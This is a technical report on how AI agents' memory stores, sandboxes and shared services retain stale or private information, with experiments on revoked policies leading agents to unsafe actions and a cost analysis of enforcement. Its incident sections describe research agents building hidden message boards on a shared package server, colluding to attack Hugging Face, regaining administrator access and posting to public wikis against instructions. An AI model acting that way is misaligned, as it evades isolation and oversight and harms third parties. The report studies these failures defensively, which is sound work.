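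1. The researchers write both policies into the store and mark the old one as revoked.
2. A user asks the agent an ordinary question about a deploy.
3. The store returns the ten records closest in meaning to the question. On Graphiti, and on Mem0 with one setting changed, these include both policies, with the revoked one first.
4. The application copies the text of the records into the agent's prompt, but not their dates or marks.
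5. The agent either approves the deploy, which is the unsafe action, or chooses the safe alternative.

The scenarios include approving a deploy, sending personal data to outside vendors, deleting backups after a suspected breach and reading card numbers aloud. For each system and defense, nine models faced each scenario ten times, for a total of 810 trials. With no defense, agents approved the deploy in 140 of 180 trials.

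| Defense | When it acts | Unsafe actions on Graphiti and Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 43.1% |
| Added instruction to disregard superseded facts | As the agent decides | 37.2% |
| Output filter that blocks actions against current policy | After the agent decides | 18.1% |
| Store-level filter that returns only unrevoked records | Before the agent reads | 0 of 1,620 |

Mem0 is in the table only because the researchers switched on an option that returns expired records. By default, Mem0 withheld the old policy and no agent acted unsafely. With the option on and the same data, agents acted unsafely in 341 of 810 trials. LangMem and Cognee kept no revoked record in this part of the study, and Zep cannot accept a record that is already marked.

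The researchers gave the output filter the text of the revoked policies, which a deployed filter would not have, but it still let many unsafe actions through. In a further test on Graphiti, agents could call decoy tools, including a shell. A guard that refused dangerous shell commands left dangerous tool use at 62 in 360 runs, the same as with no defense. It refused only nine commands, because the old policies also permitted actions that its rules did not classify as dangerous. The store-level filter reduced dangerous tool use to 8.

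Every model acted on revoked policies in some trials. The rates ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, both of which Shen and colleagues class as efficient models. They found no link between capability tier and unsafe actions, though with three models per tier they could have detected only a strong one. Stronger models did not appear safer on average: the rate was 48% for the flagship tier, 44% for the efficient tier and 38% for the open-weight tier. The added instruction helped Gemini-2.5-Flash most, lowering its rate to 46.1%. It made no difference to GLM-5.2, and the rate for Gemma-3-27B rose from 38.9% to 43.3%.

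The rate of unsafe actions varied even more across scenarios than across models. Agents acted unsafely in 81.0% of trials in the four scenarios where the system prompt contained no relevant rule, compared with 12.9% in the five where it explicitly forbade the unsafe action. Naming the forbidden action may therefore work much better than a general instruction to ignore old facts. But the two groups of scenarios differed in other ways, and the researchers never ran the same scenario with and without its prohibition. For example, models may refuse to delete audit logs even when the prompt doesn't forbid it.

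### What the instruction left out

The agent's prompt contained two contradictory policy statements with no date or mark on either, so an agent that tried to obey the added instruction had to guess which policy to disregard. The store-level filter could read the mark that was missing from the prompt. The comparison therefore changed both what applied the rule and whether it had the information needed to do so. The 37.2% rate reflects missing information as well as any failure to comply.

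The store-level filter was almost guaranteed to produce zero unsafe actions, because it removes the old policy and the agent then sees only the policy that forbids the action. In three baseline conditions without the revoked policy, agents took no unsafe actions in 2,430 trials. The filter's result confirms that the revoked record caused the unsafe actions and that marking it correctly is enough for the filter to prevent them. It does not show that software is better than an agent at judging which policy is in force.

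A fairer test would show the agent the marks and then instruct it to ignore revoked records. Shen and colleagues did not run one, but Murshed (2026) ran a similar test in *StaleBench*. The benchmark contains questions about 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for now. The word "now" in the question acts roughly like an instruction to ignore old values. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same record first for every question. One also returned outdated versions of the fact, and the other had overwritten them.

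| Model | Years shown? | Correct with old versions present | Correct with old versions overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | No | 68.4% | 97.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Without dates, Qwen's answers depended heavily on the order of the records. Qwen was 22.9 points less accurate with results sorted newest first than with unsorted results. When Murshed reversed the order of the records in the prompt, Qwen was 13.9 points more accurate with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones. With a year beside each record, Qwen did as well as it did with the old versions removed.

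This strongly supports the missing-information explanation, although looking up a cyclist's team is easier than deciding whether a policy permits a deployment. How old facts are presented may also matter. In a test from *Ground Truth First* (2026), a memory that showed superseded facts as dated links in a graph scored 72 out of 81, while one that presented the history in prose scored 79.

Other experiments confirm that unmarked old records do harm, but none of them tested an instruction. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used scripted agents whose environment suddenly changed. After the change, agents that kept every old memory active succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for agents with no memory and 95.0% for agents whose store revoked contradicted memories. In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) found that leaving replaced facts active lowered a language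 model's score by 23 to 33 percentage points on three sets of questions. Their system still kept the old facts so that it could answer questions about the past, such as who someone's previous employer was.

### The same comparison for data sharing

In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) studied rules on who may receive company data. In one case, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder temporarily holds a file on pay that only the personnel department and managers may see, but this restriction doesn't appear in anything the agent can read. The benchmark contains 60 risky cases like this one and 60 harmless ones, and five models attempted all 120.

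Without any rules in the prompt, the models broke the policy in 286 of 300 attempts at risky cases. When the prompt included the general rules, but still not the facts about particular files and people, they broke it in 122. The instruction helped some models far more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the policy in 25% of the risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

The researchers then applied two outside checks to recordings of the runs without rules, which contained 304 violations. A simple filter that looked for sums of money and words such as "salary" missed 182 of them. A checker called Sentinel, which had a complete record of each file's restrictions and each person's role, missed 37 and wrongly flagged five recordings. With these results, the two studies cover three of the four combinations that a fair comparison needs:

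| | Instructed agent | Outside filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the deciding facts | Unsafe in 37.2% of trials (Shen and colleagues); violations in 40.7% of risky attempts (Wu and Gong) | Missed 60% of violations (Wu and Gong) |
| With the deciding facts | Tested in neither study | No unsafe actions (Shen and colleagues); missed 12% of violations (Wu and Gong) |

The percentages measure different things, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. A filter without the facts it needed to decide performed poorly, as the instructed agents did. Sentinel also got worse as its records became less complete. In a separate test, it detected every violation at first, but only 52% after a random half of the people and documents were removed from its records.

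Studies of other access rules also suggest that a filter needs clean data and an exact test. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports that access checks inside a database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. An AI filter that inferred users' roles did slightly worse than a simple fixed one. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that a reference monitor called PCAS raised compliance with policies in general from 48% to 93%. The trained guard in *AgentPolicyForge* let through fewer violations than the instructed agent but did not stop them all.

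Many products still depend on the instruction. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 14 policy layers in commercial use, five of which rely on the model to follow its prompt. End users' rules usually go in the prompt, while developers can put theirs into code. A customer who wants her eyesight left out of future conversations would probably have to rely on the prompt, even if the store enforces the operator's 30-day deadline.

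### When nobody marks the revocation

In the results above, the researchers had marked the old policy themselves. They also tested revocations that arrive as ordinary text, such as a message explaining that a new policy replaces the old one. The memory system then has to recognize the change and mark the old policy itself. Mem0, LangMem and Cognee stored both policies but did not mark the old one in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked it in four and Zep in six, but Zep does not show its marks to the application, which therefore cannot filter on them.

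In independent tests of Graphiti on changing facts, Murshed found that it marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. The default search returned the current fact first for 34.7% of questions, which rose to 83.3% when Murshed ranked valid facts first.

A store can use a fixed rule to mark some records as out of date. MemStrata, the system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), turns a simple statement into a subject, a relation and a value. If a new value arrives for the same subject and relation, the system closes the old record. It has a language model judge other text. But *STALE* (2026) emphasizes that later information can make a record out of date without contradicting it. If a customer mentions that she has moved abroad, the agent's note about her local courier is probably useless, even though she never mentioned the courier.

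A 30-day deadline mostly avoids this problem, but it remains when a customer sends a message withdrawing a complaint, because some program has to work out which records the message affects.

### A guard that looks for contradictions

Shen and colleagues built a guard for stores with missing marks. It sits between the agent and the store and examines each set of results in two stages. It first withholds any record that the store has visibly marked as revoked. It then compares the remaining records in pairs and calculates how much their vocabulary overlaps:

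overlap(x, y) = |W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)

Here W(x) is the set of meaningful words in record x. Two records conflict if the overlap is at least 0.45 and they contain opposite words, different quantities or a different number of negations. Two notes on deploy approval, one requiring 1 reviewer and the other 2, would probably conflict. The guard withholds the older record if it knows both dates, and otherwise keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version treated the higher-ranked record as the current one. On a store that supplied no dates, that version withheld the current policy and raised the unsafe-action rate from 0% to 100%.

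When the researchers had set the marks themselves, the guard withheld all 30 revoked records and none of the 136 current ones. This was the easy case, because the guard was reading the same marks as the store-level filter. With revocations in ordinary text, the results were mixed:

| System | Unsafe actions without the guard, of 810 | Unsafe actions with the guard, of 810 |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, default | 5, with a store-level filter | 0 |
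| Mem0, returning expired records | 24, with a store-level filter | 0 |
| Zep | 364 | 315 |
| Graphiti | 81 | 83 |
| Cognee | 44 | 53 |

The guard helped on Mem0, where a store-level filter had no marks to use. On Zep it withheld only 4 of 14 revoked records, because Zep had split each policy into several facts and revoked only some of them. On Graphiti and Cognee, agents took slightly more unsafe actions with the guard than without it, because two records can conflict even when neither replaces the other.

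Even without the guard, agents on Graphiti acted unsafely in 10% of these trials, compared with 44% when the researchers had written the policies directly. The ordinary text explained that one policy replaced another, and some of that explanation may have reached the agent. That would again fit the missing-information account, but the study did not test this possibility.

Across all configurations, the guard wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records when revocations arrived as ordinary text. It withheld 6 of 24 on Mem0 when it was set to return expired records, 1 of 14 on Graphiti and 1 of 36 on Zep. The other 14 were among the 58 current records in LangMem, Cognee and Mem0's default configuration. These errors may leave the agent with no current policy to follow.

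A system that edits its store can make the same kind of mistake permanently. Murshed rebuilt a method called ERASE, in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. When GLM-4.6 made the decisions, the current fact ranked first in the results for 95.3% of questions. When the smaller Qwen model made them, 20 of the 150 facts tested did not appear in the results in any version, and some of the deleted facts were about people or organizations that the new fact did not mention.

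Correct filtering can also hide something the user needs. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) describes FR-Bank, a memory system that labels canceled plans but hides them from ordinary searches. It passed only 5% of questions about retracted information. A user who asks about Saturday's hike may need to know that it was canceled, but the agent may be unable to tell her if the plan is hidden. Under the 30-day rule, by contrast, a customer who asks about an expired complaint should get no details, so hiding it is intended.

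### Decisions that outlast the policy

In the main experiment, each agent made one decision and recorded nothing. Shen and colleagues also ran a test on Graphiti in which an agent recorded an unsafe decision and a new agent later took on a related task. The store-level filter still removed the revoked policy, but the recorded decision was not marked.

When the researchers wrote the decisions directly into the store, the new agents acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs on the first later task and 83.1% on the third, even with the filter on. When the decisions went through Graphiti's ordinary process for adding memories, the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%. That process left only 22 of 358 decisions in the store as current records. In 19 of those 22 cases, the next agent acted unsafely with the filter on.

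A second agent reviewing the first one's work usually missed the error if it read from the same store. Without the filter, 341 of 354 reviewers chose the unsafe action after the first agent had done so, although they never saw its proposal directly. Even when the first agent recorded nothing, 294 of 360 reviewers chose the unsafe action, because their own searches returned the revoked policy. Filtering every agent's searches from the start reduced unsafe actions to zero.

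A recorded decision is derived from the old policy, so a filter can withhold both only if the store links them, as DeLLM links messages to replies.

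## Incident reports: state kept outside the sanctioned store

A filter in the memory service can't withhold a note that the agent left somewhere else. Residual state, the information that survives outside the sanctioned store, can come from entirely ordinary work. Suppose the support agent deals with the broken lamp by opening the customer's photos, correcting a faulty order form in the company's code, writing to the courier and passing the replacement order to a second agent. By the end of the day, parts of the complaint could be in any of these places:

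| Place | What ordinary work may leave there | Does a sandbox reset clear it? | Who could govern it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working files | A draft reply that quotes the complaint | Yes, unless a snapshot or export keeps a copy | The operator |
| Code repositories | A test case built from the customer's order | No, once the agent has pushed it | The repository's owner, who must also clear its history |
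| Caches | The customer's photos, saved to avoid a second download | Only a cache inside the sandbox | The operator, or the provider of an outside cache |
| Logs | The text of each tool call | Only logs inside the sandbox | The operator, the logging service and the model's provider |
| Tickets and messages | A ticket note, an email to the courier | No | The company for its tickets, the recipient for an email |
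| Shared services | A photo uploaded to a file converter | No | Whoever runs the service |
| Public web pages | A question on the courier's help forum | No | The site's owner |
| Other agents | The instructions for the replacement order | No | The other agent's operator |

The operator can set deletion deadlines for its own files, caches and logs. For storage that someone else runs, it needs an agreement with that party, or it has to stop the agent from writing there. An agreement is of little use for a public page, because readers can copy the page before its owner deletes it.

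### By-products and notes

Some residual state, such as the cached photos, is a by-product of the task. An agent may also leave a note on purpose, for a later run or for another agent.

An instruction such as "Leave no notes for later runs" doesn't cover the cached photos, so an agent could obey it while the cache kept them for a year. If the operator closes the route by which a by-product reaches a shared service, the by-product stops arriving, but an agent that is trying to leave a note may look for another route. A deletion timer works on both by-products and deliberate notes, because it depends only on a file's age, not on why the agent wrote it.

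### OpenAI's package server, May to July 2026

In an incident at OpenAI, agents left both by-products and notes on a shared server. The company was training and testing new research models in sandboxes, and most of these agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. But many could reach the same package server, an internal service called Artifactory that supplied software. On May 8, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that could not complete its task tried to reach the internet through this server. The attempt failed but incidentally left a file there. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a message on the server asking other agents to upload it.

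Starting the next day, agents in other runs found such messages and began adding their own. Each run had its own sandbox, but the server outlasted them all, so it belonged to W, P and R. The agents left messages using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages, so they did not have to break into anything.

OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that such channels often began during training, when an agent left a note in an outside system, usually as a memory aid for itself. Other agents found the note and inferred that they could communicate in the same place. A support agent's handover note in a shared folder could become a message board in the same way, without any agent having planned it.

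OpenAI had several chances to notice the message board. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using it. On June 27, a monitoring alert led responders to an evaluation that was using the server for messages, but the on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. The traffic grew until the server failed late on July 4.

OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6, it brought a rebuilt server online, removed the shared login from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make. The rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand the significance of the messages at the time.

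The company also kept the old server's storage, which presumably still held the messages. An operator legally required to erase those messages would have needed a separate deadline for deleting that copy, even though the agents could no longer read it.

### A second message board

Evaluations resumed on July 7. On July 8, agents set up another message board on the rebuilt server, in a form the new restrictions did not block. OpenAI first described these events publicly at a security conference in August, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). The company had closed the routes it knew about, but agents could still write to the server by another route, which complete mediation would have required it to check as well.

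The agents that started the new board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI found that some of its models had learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training had then reinforced the habit. It thinks this probably made the agents more likely to think of using the server as a message board.

The habit therefore remained after the server was cleared. Lampson's condition that a program keep nothing within itself holds for a language model only while its weights stay fixed. When a company trains a model on the results of earlier runs, the weights can retain something from those runs, and neither resetting the sandbox nor rebuilding the server changes the weights. An operator that only runs a finished model, as in the support example, doesn't have this problem unless it or its supplier trains on the agent's work.

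OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the second board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the board between July 8 and July 13. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find information about how the evaluation scored their work.

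The board let work continue after individual runs ended. An agent that joined about ten hours after the board began received a research dossier from an earlier agent with the same task. Some agents also arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs ended.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing its source. On July 19, an alert about unusual account activity at OpenAI led the company to its own agents, and it connected them to the attack the next day. Also on July 19, agents from a separate evaluation, running on a different internal model, found material from the earlier activity in the package server's cache and used it to regain administrator access.

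The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and read transcripts that the company supplied. Their inquiry mostly covered July 7 to July 13, so it is good evidence on the second board. They did not check OpenAI's account of the first board, the company's response or the events of July 19.

### What OpenAI changed

Earlier in July, OpenAI had tried to keep a shared service and restrict how agents used it. On July 20, it disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. It then blocked the research sandboxes from reaching the package server and finally removed the server from that environment. Removing the server took it out of both W and R, whatever form a message took.

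The longer-term changes combine several kinds of control:

- High-risk runs get sandboxes based on virtual machines, with two separate layers of network restriction. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these runs can still reach.
- Monitoring software examines the agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
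- New rules set out when staff must escalate a problem, and unauthorized coordination between agents or between runs is one of the triggers.
- New training rewards agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible, and teaches them to distrust unauthorized instructions.

OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models. The environment enforces the sandbox and network changes, while the new training relies on the agent's learned behavior. Monitoring falls between the two because it can stop a run without the agent's cooperation but can also misclassify what the agent is doing.

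OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for and had improved its detection of these behaviors during the investigation. A new kind of leftover note might be harder to recognize.

Another of its findings favors instructions. In preliminary tests after the incident, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. The tests changed the prompt and software together, so they don't show how much the prompt contributed. They also measured attacks on infrastructure, not whether agents left notes behind.

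### Notes on public websites

OpenAI's agents also left notes outside the company. In September 2026, independent researchers from the Nightingale Collective published a report on collusion.wiki about roughly 18,000 posts by AI agents. Most were on DSE Wiki, an old German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

The agents were answering timed series of questions that required looking up facts online. The researchers think the agents were supposed to read websites but not write to them. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so a later run could use a posted answer instead of repeating the research.

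The posts began as lists of links on May 24. A moderator noticed and cleaned up the pages on June 2, according to Willison, but from June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. At the peak, the agents created about 400 pages a day and the administrator deleted around 100, Gulf News reports in *Researchers say thousands of AI agents turned an obscure German wiki*. The edits largely stopped on June 22, and the administrator needed about five more weeks to remove the remaining pages.

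Even then, most of the text survived. DSE Wiki keeps earlier versions of any edit longer than 64 characters, and the researchers used them to reconstruct the deleted pages. They now host a copy with personal information redacted, and Willison has published the data as a downloadable database. If one of the posts had contained the lamp complaint, the support agent's operator would have had to ask three parties to delete it, and other readers might still have had copies. A later agent with ordinary web access could find any copy still online.

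The researchers first attributed the posts to OpenAI on circumstantial evidence. Many of the agents had given themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. OpenAI's tool for fetching web pages usually requested a page within minutes of an edit. Visitors using internet addresses registered to OpenAI first came to the wiki on June 21, and the agents stopped posting a day later.

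OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that the agents were its own, after Reuters reported the case. *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that company officials had known about the posts for weeks. OpenAI did not comment on the details, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. It remains unclear whether the agents were in training or under evaluation, and whether OpenAI's intervention ended the posting. The company acknowledged not disclosing the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

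The search for similar posts soon spread to other websites, where the evidence was weaker. By September 10, volunteers claimed to have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were just a handful of posts. Many had not been independently confirmed, and most of the new sites had not been linked to a company.

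On October 5 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. This summary comes from a consultant's blog post, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), which emphasizes that the foundation discovered the activity itself.

The wiki case supports the earlier warning that a read-only network limit may leave some websites in W. A blocklist would probably have missed a nearly abandoned wiki. An allowlist would have blocked it, but the agents' task required searching the open web.

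In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which a model designed for long tasks posted publicly on GitHub against its instructions. Of these incidents, it is the closest to a broken agent-honored rule, because an instruction covered the action. One case shows that such an instruction can fail, but not how often it does.

### How far the incidents apply to a retention rule

One well-documented example is enough to show that resetting each sandbox doesn't clear a service the sandboxes share. This is true regardless of how often agents misbehave, since even a helpful support agent might upload a customer's photo to a shared file converter. Operators may overlook such services because they think of them as tools, not storage. OpenAI's package server was meant for downloading software, and an operator who planted a test phrase only in the obvious storage places would have missed that server.

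The incident doesn't show how often agents would break a retention rule. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on July 8, and roughly 1,200 used the board, but these numbers don't give a useful failure rate because the investigators do not report how many agents came across the board and ignored it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Agents with no legitimate way to finish had a much stronger reason to look for help than a support agent normally has.

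The test settings also differed from ordinary products. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI offers customers. The more an agent reasoned about its task, the more likely it was to take part in the board.

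The agents were breaking rules on isolation. Nobody had told them to keep a record for only 30 days, so the incidents provide no direct evidence on whether an agent would remember such a deadline or find every copy of a complaint. They do provide some evidence on how well agents keep to limits they recognize when under pressure. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack on Hugging Face grew, over 90% soon joined it, although many recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One agent had decided against an unauthorized step but took it after another agent posted a message telling it to proceed. Other agents declined to take part.

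A support agent could face a milder version of the same pressure if a colleague's agent left a message in a ticket asking it to keep the complaint past day 30 for an unfinished insurance claim. The support agent would have to judge whether the other agent had the authority to extend the deadline. A timer in the store would delete the record on schedule, even if the request was legitimate, unless the operator had given someone a way to approve exceptions.

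## What enforcement costs

Even a simple timer takes staff time, because someone has to approve or deny each request to keep a complaint past day 30. Enforcement can also make the agent slower or worse at its job, and adding it to a running system may mean stopping the system for a while.

### Lost performance

An agent that forgets may repeat work it has already done. *CoReMem* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured this with coding agents that fixed a series of bugs in one repository. Every version of the test kept the agents' edits in the repository and varied only their notes on earlier tasks. The support agent would be in a similar position after 30 days, when it would no longer have its case notes but would still have the company's tickets. The table gives the results for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes.

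| Notes on earlier tasks | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task, including upkeep of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 35.1 | 32,200 |
| Full history | 22.4% | 32.6 | 39,000 |
| Mem0 | 21.5% | 35.9 | 68,700 |
| MemOp | 23.4% | 33.5 | 50,400 |
| ReasoningBank | 25.2% | 34.3 | 67,500 |
| CoReMem, untrained model | 23.4% | 31.8 | 32,400 |
| CoReMem, trained model | 25.7% | 29.2 | 28,500 |

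The agent did at most 4.7 percentage points worse without notes. Part of that gap came from training, because the researchers had trained the model in the last row to use its notes. For that model, they attributed a gain of 2.3 points to the notes themselves. Mem0, MemOp and ReasoningBank used more tokens than they saved, here and on two other models.

The gains were also small in a test designed to favor memory. *VibeMemBench* (2026) used only coding tasks on which a lesson from earlier work had already helped one model, then gave the same lessons to five others. The share of tasks solved rose by 1.1 to 4.5 points for four of them and did not improve for the fifth, and all the uncertainty ranges included zero. When existing memory systems had to find a useful lesson themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of model and system failed to beat the same model without memory.

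*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that memory helped more on hard tasks. On 133 tasks that Claude Code usually failed, memory raised its success rate from 35.3% to as much as 42.6%. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, the rate fell from 94.0% to an average of 93.3% or 93.5% when the history included unrelated work. That drop is less than one task in 50, too small to establish harm. However, a review of failures on tasks the agent had reliably solved without memory found 115 cases in which it had followed a remembered solution that didn't fit. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains from memory across six coding benchmarks.

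*MemoryArena* (2026) tests tasks in which each part depends on earlier ones, such as buying a lens that fits a camera from a previous session. Du reports that completion on this benchmark fell from over 80% to about 45% when an agent had only its long context instead of an active memory. The benchmark's main results don't show this drop. No method averaged above 20%, and the same model scored 16% with its whole history in the prompt, 12% to 14% with memory systems, and 17% to 20% with searches of past records. All of these methods kept some history, so the results don't measure the effect of forgetting. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran the travel-planning tasks with a small model and found that every type of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, too low to tell them apart.

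Forgetting does far more harm when someone asks about the past. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions about long chat histories. The models answered 9.0% to 17.6% of the questions correctly without the history, 58.6% to 84.0% with the whole history in the prompt, and 72.2% to 90.0% with a plain search of the original messages. All 11 dedicated memory systems did worse than the plain search on all three models.

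Ding and colleagues collected several similar findings, in which a simple baseline beat purpose-built memory. The winning baselines usually keep the original history, so these findings are evidence against elaborate memory software more than against memory, and they don't show that forgetting is harmless. One study in the survey does support forgetting. Notes that a model repeatedly merged and rewrote helped at first, then made the agent perform worse than it did with no memory. Deleting notes after a set time might have improved that agent's work.

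A plain search can also make a retention rule easier to enforce, because a deletion job only has to find messages and their index entries, not summaries. The loss in accuracy may be small with a strong model. The similarly named *MemoryTax* (2026) found that Mem0 scored 78% and the full history 74% with the older GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-6 Luna, Mem0 scored 80% and the full history 92%, and with Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 95%.

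The support agent's loss would also depend on what the rule deletes. Li and colleagues removed one kind of content at a time from the record of a coding task and measured the effect on the next task. The next task took longer when they removed the commands or the parts of the code that the agent had read, but not when they removed the agent's reasoning. Notes that recorded mainly where to look and what to run had only 6% of the record's text, but the typical saving in steps was as large as with the full record. A support agent's equivalent might be "For damaged lamps, check the courier's claims page first", which contains no case details. If the finding carries over from code to customer service, the agent could legally and safely keep much of its useful memory past the deadline.

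These experiments compared types of memory or removed it entirely, and none deleted records at a fixed age. An operator could measure how much its own deadline reduces the agent's performance by replaying past tickets twice, once with all the agent's notes and once with only those less than 30 days old.

### Restores and checks

Resetting a sandbox takes much less time than rebuilding what the reset discards. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) timed both on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, using an agent that tried alternative repairs and repeatedly returned to an earlier state.

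| Method | Time to save the state | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| Copy the files, restart and repeat earlier actions | no saved process | 14.2 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Copying files took only 4% of the 14.2 seconds. Restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and repeating its earlier actions took 51%. DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed since the last save.

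Saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time with the existing methods, but this workload restores the sandbox many times within one task. Half a second would matter little for a support agent that resets once per run. Slower file edits might matter more. Dong and colleagues point out that an ordinary layered file system can copy an entire inherited file into the temporary layer when a program changes a small part of it. An agent that corrects one line in a large file would then have to wait for the whole file to copy.

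A clean sandbox also needs the right software. *Readie* (2026) describes three usual ways to supply it: a custom image, a custom snapshot, or one large shared image with many packages. Each lets the agent start without installing packages, but someone has to build the image or snapshot and keep it up to date.

Retention checks add to the delay that a memory system already causes. In *MemoryArena*, the same model took 74.2 seconds per subtask with its history in the prompt and 99.0 to 132.8 seconds with a memory system, even without retention checks. If a run makes 50 memory requests, a date check that takes 10 milliseconds per request would add half a second, while a guard model that takes 2 seconds per request would add 100 seconds. These check times are assumptions, but they show why an operator might check dates on every request and have a model judge only new records.

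### When an expiring cache is worth keeping

If the support agent does 1,000 runs a day, a 3-second restore for each run takes 50 minutes of machine time a day. If each run also takes 4 minutes to rebuild working state that the reset discarded, that adds about 67 hours a day.

The operator can avoid some of the rebuilding by taking a snapshot before the agent sees any customer data. The snapshot could include an index of the company's guidelines. To avoid rebuilding the rest, the operator can keep an approved cache outside the sandbox. A person decides what kinds of file may enter the cache, and software deletes each file on a deadline.

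If the cache saves 90% of the rebuilding time, it saves 3.6 minutes per run. Machine time costs $0.50 an hour, and maintaining the cache takes two hours of staff time a month at $90 an hour.

| Runs per day | Machine time saved per month | Value of the saving | Staff cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 hours | $9 | $180 | −$171 |
| 200 | 360 hours | $180 | $180 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 1,800 hours | $900 | $180 | $720 |

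At these prices, the cache pays for itself above 200 runs a day. Below that, the operator should discard the working state and rebuild it. The cache would be worth using at lower volumes if rebuilding used many model calls or if customers had to wait four minutes for a reply.

The table leaves out the harm from a leak. If each case detail leaked through the cache cost the company $5,000 on average, the $720 would cover one leak about every seven months. A cache of courier price lists would leak far less often than that. Customers' photos are riskier, so each customer should have a separate cache, and each photo should expire within 30 days of the agent first receiving it. If most reuse happens within a few days, the operator could shorten the deadline to seven days and lose little reuse.

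### Blocked records and staff time

A filter may withhold useful records, as the revocation guard sometimes did. Memory systems also lose useful information without any retention rule. He and colleagues traced sampled facts through several systems and found that MemoryOS preserved 98.4% of them intact, but Memory-R2 preserved only 72.6%. An operator therefore needs to know how much information its memory software loses without the rule to tell how much additional loss the rule causes.

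Withholding a record by mistake is easier to correct than deleting it. The memory service could withhold a complaint on day 28 and delete it on day 30, which would give staff two days to notice that they still need it. If nobody responds in time, the service should delete the complaint. Otherwise staff could keep records indefinitely by not responding.

Reviewing requests for exceptions can cost more than all the restores. If 1% of the 1,000 daily runs ask to keep a record for longer and each request takes 3 minutes to decide, staff spend 30 minutes a day on them. At $90 an hour, that is $1,350 a month, compared with $12.50 for the machine time of the restores. The operator could reduce this cost by handling common cases in code, such as extending the deadline while the ticket system shows an open insurance claim. Staff would then review only the unusual requests and be less likely to approve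 everything out of habit.

Someone must also keep the list of writable places current. If an agent has 12 connected tools and each changes twice a year, the list needs a review about every two weeks, even if the operator never adds a tool. Each review includes checking the new documentation and running the test with a distinctive phrase.

### Evidence for a later investigation

Deletion can remove the evidence that staff need after something goes wrong. The investigations of OpenAI's second message board and of the posts on DSE Wiki both relied on saved records. More than seven weeks passed between the first message on OpenAI's package server and the company's security incident, so a log that deleted entries after 30 days would have lost that message by then.

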